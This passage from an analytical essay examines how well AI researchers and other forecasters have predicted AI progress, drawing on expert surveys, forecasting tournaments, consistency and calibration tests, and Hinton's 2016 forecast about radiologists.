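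The other source of extra practice is history. Researchers can learn from computer chess without having worked on it, just as fireground commanders learn from fires that other crews describe. But each crew fights different fires, so a commander who listens to ten crews hears about many separate cases. AI researchers all share the same history, so a thousand of them studying chess, Go, speech and vision still have only four cases between them. They also know how each one ended, which makes it hard to practise guessing.

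Yearly forecasts can give researchers several times as much feedback as multi-year ones, but only if they record their forecasts. Even then, the feedback tests their judgment about one year ahead rather than three or twenty.

### Consistency as a test of expertise

Some tests of expertise don't require any outcomes. James Shanteau, who compared the professions in which experts do well and badly, later developed one with a colleague. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, argue that an expert must do at least two things: respond differently to different cases, and respond similarly to similar ones. They combine the two in a ratio:

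Expertise index = discrimination / inconsistency

"Discrimination" here means only that the answers differ between cases, unlike in probability forecasting. To calculate the ratio, you give someone several cases, each at least twice, and divide the variation in answers between cases by the variation between repeated answers to the same case. Both are measured by the mean squares from a standard analysis of variance.

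Suppose two researchers each give the probability that AI will reach three milestones within five years, and answer again a week later without looking at their first answers.

| Milestone | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20%, then 30% | 30%, then 50% |
| Second | 45%, then 55% | 60%, then 40% |
| Third | 70%, then 80% | 50%, then 70% |

Researcher A's milestone averages are 25, 50 and 75, and the overall average is 50. The mean square between milestones is 2 × (25² + 0² + 25²) / 2 = 1,250. Each answer is 5 points from its milestone's average, so the mean square within milestones is 6 × 5² / 3 = 50, and the ratio is 25. Researcher B's averages are 40, 50 and 60, so the mean square between milestones is 200. Each answer is 10 points from its milestone's average, so the mean square within milestones is 6 × 10² / 3 = 200, and the ratio is 1. B's answers to different questions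 therefore differ no more than you would expect from how much B's answers to the same question vary.

In two studies, Weiss and Shanteau found that the ratio distinguished experts from non-experts. But a high ratio can't show that the expert is right. Someone who used a fixed astrological table to date AI milestones would give different dates for different milestones and the same dates again a week later, so their ratio would be infinite. A low ratio is more informative, because a person whose answers to the same question vary that much can't be using a reliable cue. The second round of questions has to come soon after the first, or sensible updates in response to news will look like inconsistency.

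### How wording changes researchers' dates

Surveys by AI Impacts come close to such a consistency test. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. They asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labour", defined as when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. They assigned the questions at random, so chance differences between the groups can't explain a large gap between their answers.

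In all three published waves, the dates by which the researchers gave the two milestones a 50% chance were far apart. The milestones should arrive at about the same time, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that do every task better than people can also do every job better.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
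| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates from the two questions differ by 69 years. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to estimate dates for four occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. That may have made them think of difficult cases. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which could also have made its dates earlier. Neither difference seems big enough to explain the gap.

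The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. For machines that do every task, the chance reached 50% after 17 years in the first group's answers and after 34 years in the second group's.

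Grace and colleagues got these figures by fitting curves to the answers, but the difference also appears in the raw medians, which Adamczewski (2024) reports in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* People asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 20 years, while people asked for the chance after a set number of years gave medians of 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years. The effect also appears for a single job. The median answer in one group was a 50% chance that AI could replace retail salespeople by 2043, while only about 15% of the other group put the 50% point later than that.

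Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same speed, the median area would get there in 19 years. This is close to the 24 years from the direct question about tasks and far below the 93 years from the question about occupations. Of the three questions, only this one drew directly on the researchers' own experience, although they still had to guess what fraction of the work was done.

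The date also depends on whether one uses the median forecast or the average one. Adamczewski combined the two milestones and took the median, which gave even odds by 2073. He has very low confidence that the median is the better choice and recommends reporting a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103.

These effects appeared in a careful survey. Grace and colleagues wrote individually to about 20,000 researchers, paid people to take part, and tested the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered. They found the effects because they deliberately varied the wording, which many surveys don't do. In *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Grace (2025) says that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, but that this doesn't show whether their combined forecast is any good, since individual errors may cancel out. Errors can cancel out if they point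 in different directions, but an error caused by the wording pushes everyone who reads it the same way. A larger sample won't remove that error, and nobody knows which wording produces the most accurate forecasts.

Each respondent saw only one version, so the surveys can't provide a Weiss–Shanteau ratio for any individual. But the two ways of asking gave answers 17 years apart, which shows that typical researchers don't have a settled date in mind that they report when asked. Grace and colleagues did not run the same comparison on predictions about training runs, so it is unclear how much of the problem is specific to long-range forecasts and how much comes from being unused to probabilities.

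AI Impacts ran a fourth wave in 2024. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were coming soon, but they do not seem to be out yet, and in 2026 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. The dates in the table are therefore three years old and a poor guide to what researchers expect now. The wording effects are probably more durable, since they appeared in every published wave.

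### Intervals that cannot all be right

Overconfidence can also show up before anyone knows the outcome. In late 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning security researcher, asked readers of his website to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. For most quantities he asked for a 90% confidence interval, a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

One question was what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Carlini (2025) found that readers' 90% confidence ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be. For example, if half of the readers say 60–80% and the other half say 85–99%, no result falls in both ranges, so at least half of the readers must be wrong. If all the ranges had deserved 90% confidence, about 90% of them would have contained the answer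 on average. Bad luck can't explain this, because the limit of one half applies to every possible result.

A range of 0–100% was certain to contain the right answer. Some readers gave a range that ended below 50%, although Carlini thought an existing model could probably already beat half of the participants in some contests. He reports similar overconfidence across all the questions, both from people who expected AGI soon and from people who expected AI to come to nothing.

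His respondents were readers who volunteered, not a sample of machine learning researchers, so the result doesn't show that researchers are equally overconfident. The same check would work on researchers, though, and would take an afternoon instead of three years. The check can show that a group is overconfident but not which of its members are, since the readers who gave wide ranges may have been well calibrated.

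## How researchers' forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Enough forecasts of AI progress have passed their target dates to show how accurate the forecasters were, but most of them were not researchers who train models. Some surveys count economists and policy staff as AI experts, and others accept anyone who volunteers, so each survey's result depends heavily on who took part.

### One year ahead

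AI Digest asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most of the 421 respondents had found the survey through its newsletter or through posts on X. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but 80% of those had five years or less. That leaves about 60 people with longer experience, and they may not have trained large models. The respondents also expected unusually fast progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

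| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
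| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a baseline set by human experts. The starting scores include results from o3, a model OpenAI announced while people were still submitting forecasts.

The median forecasts for the benchmarks were good, and two of them were almost exactly right. The accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck, because two errors roughly cancelled out. The median answer was about 30% below the eventual score before o3 appeared and about 10% above it afterwards. The largest miss was on Cybench, and the forecasters' written explanations suggest two main reasons. Some expected the benchmark to be hard and did not extend the existing trend in scores. Many also thought that AI companies would avoid publishing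 high hacking scores because those scores would attract scrutiny. Experience with training runs might help with the first mistake, but it doesn't teach anyone which scores a company will publish.

Between a third and two fifths of the respondents also gave 80% intervals. Averaged across the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the outcome. These respondents did far better than the readers Carlini surveyed, although he asked about outcomes two or more years ahead. The 81% figure comes from 684 intervals, but these covered only five results, all from the same year.

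For revenue, only 58% of the intervals contained the outcome. The survey gave people an out-of-date starting figure, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But this doesn't explain the whole error. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8 times, so their forecasts would have been too low even with the correct starting figure.

Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by forecasting 50% every time. Three related ratings from one company are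 weak evidence, but they fit the general pattern that the group predicted benchmarks better than it predicted anything else.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected them later. The later group scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Epoch AI did not compare people by experience, so it is unclear whether the 60 or so experienced participants did better than the rest.

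### A researcher who improved after a year

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters on the forecasting site Hypermind predicted the best AI scores on two benchmarks a year later. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, describes the results. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects, the superforecasters expected the best score to rise from 44% to 57%, and it reached 68%. On MATH, a set of problems from high school mathematics contests, they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%.

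Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH had been even lower, although he thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did. In mid-2022 he forecast the MATH and MMLU results for July 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a result that low or lower, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. Both are close to the middle, where a good forecaster's results should often fall.

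*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes from Steinhardt's work that machine learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. But the evidence about researchers from these contests is mainly two results from one professor. His improvement fits the idea that people can learn from a large, clear error within a year, but he could also have improved simply by raising all his forecasts after a shock, which requires no insight into how models work.

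### Three years ahead

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. There were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* swaps the two figures.

Few of the 80 experts worked on AI. So few of them answered some AI questions that *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* grouped them with specialists in other subjects. A person could also count as an AI expert in this tournament without having built models.

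By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the outcome of each of the four main AI questions.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
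| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected much less progress than happened. On the olympiad question, the experts' Brier score would be 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95, where lower is better and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Still, the experts gave every outcome 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did.

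If the four outcomes were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But all four depended heavily on the same general progress in language models. If the four amount to a single result, the ratio is only about 3.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities.

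### Skill or optimism?

The experts may have forecast AI better because they know about AI, or because people tend to expect progress in whatever they work on. The tournament's climate questions support the second explanation, because the domain experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did and were further off. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the domain experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

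The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology. This made their forecasts look better than the superforecasters' on AI, which advanced quickly, but worse on green technology, which advanced slowly. Different experts answered the two sets of questions, so a few people who are optimistic about everything can't explain this. But people may go into a field because they expect it to succeed. A group that knew nothing about either field but always expected faster progress than the superforecasters would have had the same pattern of wins and losses on these six questions.

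The experts were not optimistic about everything, though. Both groups thought the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost about $100–180 million. Planned Obsolescence called this a massive underestimate and in 2023 predicted a $1 billion run by 2025. A reader who checked the tournament's full report found that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion. If so, debating with superforecasters may have reduced the experts' advantage.

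The four AI results can't show whether experts have real forecasting skill, because AI exceeded expectations on all of them. Skilled experts should also recognise where AI will make slow progress. To test that, we need a set of forecasts covering both developments that came early and ones that came late.

The tournament is also of little use for predicting when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, but only five domain experts answered.

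### The milestones of 2016

Surveys by AI Impacts provide a much better sample of working researchers. In 2016, AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) answered. They gave dates for 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the original report on the survey, gave some reasons to think that researchers could predict such dates. Individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but progress over longer periods has been fairly regular in fields such as computer hardware, and combining many people's forecasts usually improves them.

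In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander compared the researchers' median dates with what had happened by June 2023 and judged them "just right". Six milestones had arrived earlier than expected and six were overdue. Only one, beating the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*, had not happened by the date by which the researchers gave it a 90% chance.

Planned Obsolescence points out that games and robotics advanced more slowly than the researchers had expected, while language and programming advanced faster. In Alexander's table, the overdue milestones include *StarCraft*, *Angry Birds* and folding laundry, and the early ones include writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions. Translation and telephone banking are exceptions, since both involve language but were overdue. The errors mostly cancelled out across subjects, so the researchers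 were well calibrated overall but not good at predicting which parts of AI would advance first. This counts against pure optimism, which would have made their forecasts too early in every subject, but it is only weak evidence of skill.

### How firm are the grades?

Deciding when AI reached a milestone is often a matter of judgment. Alexander's table for the 2016 survey lists transcribing accented speech and building a 3D model from a video as achieved, but his table for a later survey lists both as not achieved. Without those two milestones, the tally would be four early and six overdue.

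*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) also differs from Alexander on Atari games. It counts that milestone as achieved in March 2020, when DeepMind published the program Agent57, while Alexander still considered it unachieved in 2023. By the start of 2022, it counts two of the 2016 milestones, Atari and poker, as achieved. Alexander's first table has four by then, and only poker is on both lists. Part of the difference may be that Zhang and colleagues required a public achievement and, in their main sample, followed up only 18 of the milestones.

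How accurate the researchers' forecasts look also depends on how their answers are combined. Alexander gives 2019 as the median 2016 forecast for when AI would win at poker, and a program called Pluribus did beat top players that year. Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to the 2016 answers and got mid-2021, two years late. For Atari, Alexander gives 2026, while Zhang and colleagues give late 2033.

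Researchers in the 2016 survey estimated when each milestone would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to. If no such laboratory tries, there may be no evidence of whether the milestone was feasible. Few of them have much reason to spend a year on *Angry Birds*, so the forecast for that game may have been right, even though it looks like the researchers' clearest miss.

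Zhang and colleagues tested the milestone forecasts together by adding up the probabilities given to each one, which gives the number of milestones that respondents expected. The 2016 respondents expected 3.92 by the start of 2022, and Zhang and colleagues counted two. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% interval ran from one to seven. The forecasts would therefore also have passed with Alexander's count of four, and would have failed only if almost no milestones or a great many had been reached.

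In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues collected forecasts for many of the same milestones from a new group of 296 researchers who had published at the same two conferences. The new group gave earlier dates than the 2016 group for 13 of 18 milestones, even though the new question set a higher bar by requiring a public achievement. They gave even odds that the Atari milestone would be reached by 2024. Agent57 appeared five to six months after they answered.

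### The same questions in 2022

AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey with the same wording in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the 740 researchers who answered, 45 had taken part before. The 2022 forecasts were much less accurate than those from 2016.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | First achieved, by Alexander's grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
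| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

By June 2023, Alexander counted nine milestones that had come earlier than the 2022 group expected and none that had come later. This count makes the forecasts look worse than they were, because it was too soon for any milestone to be late. Stronger evidence of error is that eight of the nine came before the date by which the researchers gave them even a 10% chance.

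Three of the nine milestones, including the victory at poker, had already happened when the survey went out, so respondents may have assumed they were misreading those questions. That wouldn't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that Alexander's judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey. The researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years. They also predicted the order of the milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

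Alexander suspects that many researchers choose a delay that sounds right for a problem of a given difficulty, whatever the year. Someone who always answers "six years" for a moderately hard problem will say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. If AI solves the problem in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the zero years expected if researchers kept the same dates and the six expected if they kept the same delays. So the 2016 forecasts may have succeeded partly because the researchers' usual delays happened to match the actual speed of AI.

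Experienced forecasters also find AI hard to predict. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical formula on both sets, but by less on the AI questions (0.88 points against 1.25). He adds that the AI questions may just have been harder.

In mathematics, the researchers' 2016 forecast was at least 40 years too late. Their median date for AI to prove new theorems fit for a top mathematics journal was 2066, twenty years later than their date for AI to write a bestselling novel. AI has already done much more than prove such theorems, and Todd notes that it had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026. By 2022 the median date had moved to 2037, which was still more than ten years too late.

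Newer answers were no better. Todd cites a December 2024 survey that asked more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow. The median was about 28 years too late. This was only one milestone, though, and a median does not show how many researchers had given an early solution a reasonable chance.

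### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Impacts surveyed researchers four times between 2016 and 2024. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper for LEAP, describes monthly surveys of a mixed group it calls experts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 of them: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. At the panel's launch, only 20 of its 76 industry members worked for the leading laboratories, counted as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia.

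The median forecast of LEAP's experts is therefore not the median forecast of researchers who build models. This made little difference in the early surveys, because the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, industry professionals, economists and policy experts. That counts against the idea that working closely with AI gives people a distinctive view of its future. If the computer scientists know something the economists don't, it hardly changes their forecasts. But the economists may have learned what the computer scientists think, in which case the forecasts would be similar because expertise had spread.

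Several of the panel's forecasts have already proved too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in a survey from November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% at about the time the survey closed, so five years of expected progress took a few weeks at most. But one reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved, and that earlier models had together solved three of them, although none had solved more than one.

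The median also hides large disagreements. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% on the same benchmark by 2030. Some panelists thought high company valuations and data center construction were signs of a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenue sharply without more staff. An expert median of 33% could mean that most experts expected moderate progress, or that some expected a boom and others a bust.

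When experts and superforecasters disagreed in the early surveys, the experts usually expected more progress. That had changed on some questions by April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of how much AI would affect society by 2040 about twice as much as experts had.

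The superforecasters on this panel, who had learned to forecast on other subjects, also gave slightly earlier dates for AGI than the AI experts. Their median was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' date for a 50% chance of AGI is around 2057, when their answers give a 62.5% chance on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100 (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

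### Todd's scoring of the past 18 months

Todd joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he compared forecasts from the panel and elsewhere with what had happened. He concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress, superforecasters and the public most and AI experts somewhat less, but that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He suggested that if a leader said something would happen in six months, a good guess was six to 18 months.

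He expected more progress than most of the panel, but AI still improved faster than he predicted on two benchmarks. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but by his figures AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

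Revenue again grew faster than expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd may have overestimated revenue growth, since he expected the leading companies to reach $225 billion by the end of the year. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

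Todd identifies two mistakes behind his low forecasts. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he was unsure whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new rates. He also treated all benchmark points as equally hard to gain. When scores are low, each doubling may take about the same amount of progress, so going from 2% to 4% may be about as hard as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points will be far too cautious. Correcting these mistakes doesn't require experience of training models. Todd says that he had corrected both by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

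Todd's ranking of the groups has the same weakness as the tournament's AI results. It covers 18 months of fast AI progress, so any group that expected faster progress would do better, whether or not it knew more. Company leaders, who benefit when investors expect rapid progress, might have ranked well even if they were only promoting their products.

Some forecasts predicted too much progress. AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, included many measurable predictions for 2025. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Todd still ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. However, it did well in a period when most people expected too little progress. A few years of slower progress would show much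 more clearly whether its writers can also predict a slowdown.

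## Whether experimental skill carries over to long-range forecasts

Past forecasts do not show whether researchers know more than other people about AI's future or just expect more from it. Premise 4 is that skill at judging training runs does not carry over to long-range forecasts. Another way to test it is to break such a forecast into parts and ask which parts the skill could help with.

### The parts of a long-range forecast

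A forecast of what AI will do in ten years depends on at least four things: whether known obstacles are fundamental, how methods will improve, how much money and computation companies will commit, and how AI will be regulated and adopted. Adoption matters less if the forecast is only about what AI could do, but it still has some effect because sales help pay for computation.

Being good at predicting one part may improve the whole forecast less than one would expect. Suppose each of the four parts independently adds an error with a standard deviation of five years to a researcher's AGI date. The total error then has a standard deviation of √(4 × 5²), or 10 years. If the researcher knew everything about one part, this would fall only to √(3 × 5²), or about 8.7 years. But the parts may not be equally uncertain. If the standard deviation were nine years for methods and 4.4 years for the other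 three parts combined, the total would still be about 10 years, but knowing everything about methods would cut it to 4.4.

Experience with training runs helps people understand obstacles. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla. Karpathy described an early OpenAI project to build an agent that used web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It learned by trial and error, but it succeeded so rarely that it had almost nothing to learn from. He now thinks the project came far too early, because such an agent has to be built on top of a language model, as today's are. This is a good explanation of the failure, but understanding an obstacle doesn't tell you how long it will take to overcome. Patel said he could easily see that models lacked continual learning, the ability to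 keep learning on the job, but had no idea whether solving that would take five years, ten or fifty.

Researchers ought to have their biggest advantage in predicting how methods will improve, but the improvements that matter most over ten years are rare. Karpathy counted two or three shifts that changed the whole field in his roughly 15 years in it, and said they came with almost surprising regularity. Three events are too few to show regularity. If such shifts happen at random at a steady average rate, three in 15 years is consistent with an average gap anywhere from under two years to about 24 years (a 95% interval).

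Researchers can learn from training runs what more computation would achieve, but not who will pay for it. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 review for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Wiblin estimates that the industry would spend around $600 billion on data centres and other capital costs that year. Computation had become about 30% cheaper each year for a decade, but the rent for a chip from 2022 had risen by half since December 2025. Investors and chip buyers are better placed than researchers to predict this spending and these prices.

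Training runs provide even fewer cues about regulation and adoption. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Rodney Brooks (2026), a roboticist who has founded several robot companies, separates the speeds of new research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change. He thinks many people wrongly assume that all four speeds are the same.

### Where the experience should help

A researcher can often refute a claim that AI will never do something, because one working example is enough. Suppose someone argues that a program trained only to predict text can't learn to add. The researcher can train a small model to predict the text of sums and test it on sums that weren't in its training data. If it gets them right, the researcher has refuted one argument for expecting AGI late, but still can't say when AGI will arrive.

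Researchers may also understand why a benchmark is hard. Wiblin reports that METR and others have found that the amount of feedback a task provides is an especially good predictor of where AI will improve fastest. A computer can check whether a program works, so developers can let a model make many attempts and reinforce whatever led to success. Running a shop gives slower and vaguer feedback, and AI models still struggled with it in 2026. Someone who had trained models this way could have guessed years ahead that AI would improve at programming before shopkeeping. This cue should stay useful longer than a feel for the current models because it concerns how models learn, although a new method that needed little feedback would make it useless. It is also a better guide to the order of developments than to their dates, and researchers predicted even the order poorly in 2022.

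Laboratory staff also have the advantage of seeing results before anyone else. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) gives an outside researcher's estimate that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. Anthropic's later announcement of its Mythos model led the researcher to change some views, but Anthropic employees who had used the model knew about it before the announcement.

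Such a head start matters less the longer the forecast. By Wiblin's account, the length of software task that AI can complete was doubling about every four months, so someone who sees a model four months before its release is about one doubling ahead. Outsiders who assumed that the public models were the best would expect AGI about four months too late. That error is large in a forecast for next summer but trivial in one for 2040. Inside information matters more over long periods if it reveals that progress has sped up or slowed down. But a laboratory could publish that information, and outsiders could then use it just as well without having trained a model.

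### Where it may mislead

Researchers spend most of their time on things that don't work yet. This teaches them a lot about current failures, but it may also make those failures seem more permanent than they are. Researchers who solve one stubborn problem after another may instead come to expect that every problem will be solved.

Incentives can distort forecasts too. The head of an AI company has a reason to tell investors AGI is near, and employees who own shares have a similar one. Sceptics can also have financial interests. Brooks, who calls some of the hype about humanoid robots delusional, runs a company that sells a different kind of robot. These incentives are a reason to check such forecasts, but they don't make them wrong.

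Self-selection could produce a large gap between researchers' and outsiders' expectations about AGI even if nobody learned anything at work. Suppose 20% of graduates expect AGI within ten years, and they are four times as likely as the others to join an AI laboratory. Among those who join, the share who expect it is (0.2 × 4) / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1), or 50%. Someone who surveyed the laboratory might conclude that working there had convinced these people, although they already believed it when they joined.

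Finally, success with one problem can make people too confident about the next. Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists is a well-known example.

### Hinton on radiologists

Hinton, who helped invent modern neural networks, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". Neural networks had recently transformed image recognition, and he thought it completely obvious that they would do better than radiologists within five years. People often leave out his next sentence, which The New Republic quotes: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, found the argument compelling at the time. He remembers that nobody on stage objected, including two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, who were sitting beside Hinton.

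Ten years later, the United States had about 10% more radiologists but still too few. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. AI has also helped make scans cheaper and faster, which increased demand for them.

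Gans separates Hinton's technical forecast, that AI would take over diagnosis from images, from his advice to stop training radiologists. The forecast was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on what radiologists do all day, and diagnosis takes up only about a third of their time. Gans and his co-authors had looked into this for a book and listed five jobs involving medical images that people would keep in the short and medium term. Gans is judging his own work and admits to gloating, but his group did study what radiologists do, which Hinton had skipped.

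In 2025, Hinton said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, as the New York Times reported in *A.I. Was Coming for Radiologists’ Jobs. So Far, They’re Just More Efficient*. This makes part of his forecast defensible, though a forecast of direction with no date can hardly be wrong. It does not justify his advice, because a country needs radiologists for the other two thirds of their work.

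The narrower claim about images has a mixed record too. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), Mousa describes a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, so Hinton was right about one task within about a year. But most such models look for a single condition in a single type of image, and a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues tested general-purpose models on deliberately difficult cases. The best model got 51% right, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. That was in November 2025, long after Hinton's five years had ended, though later models may have caught up.

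Hinton's mistake was therefore about machine learning as well as insurance and hospital jobs. Many conditions are rare, so there are few labelled images to train a model on, and a machine learning researcher should notice a shortage of training data. Hinton may have generalised from the kinds of image for which data was plentiful.

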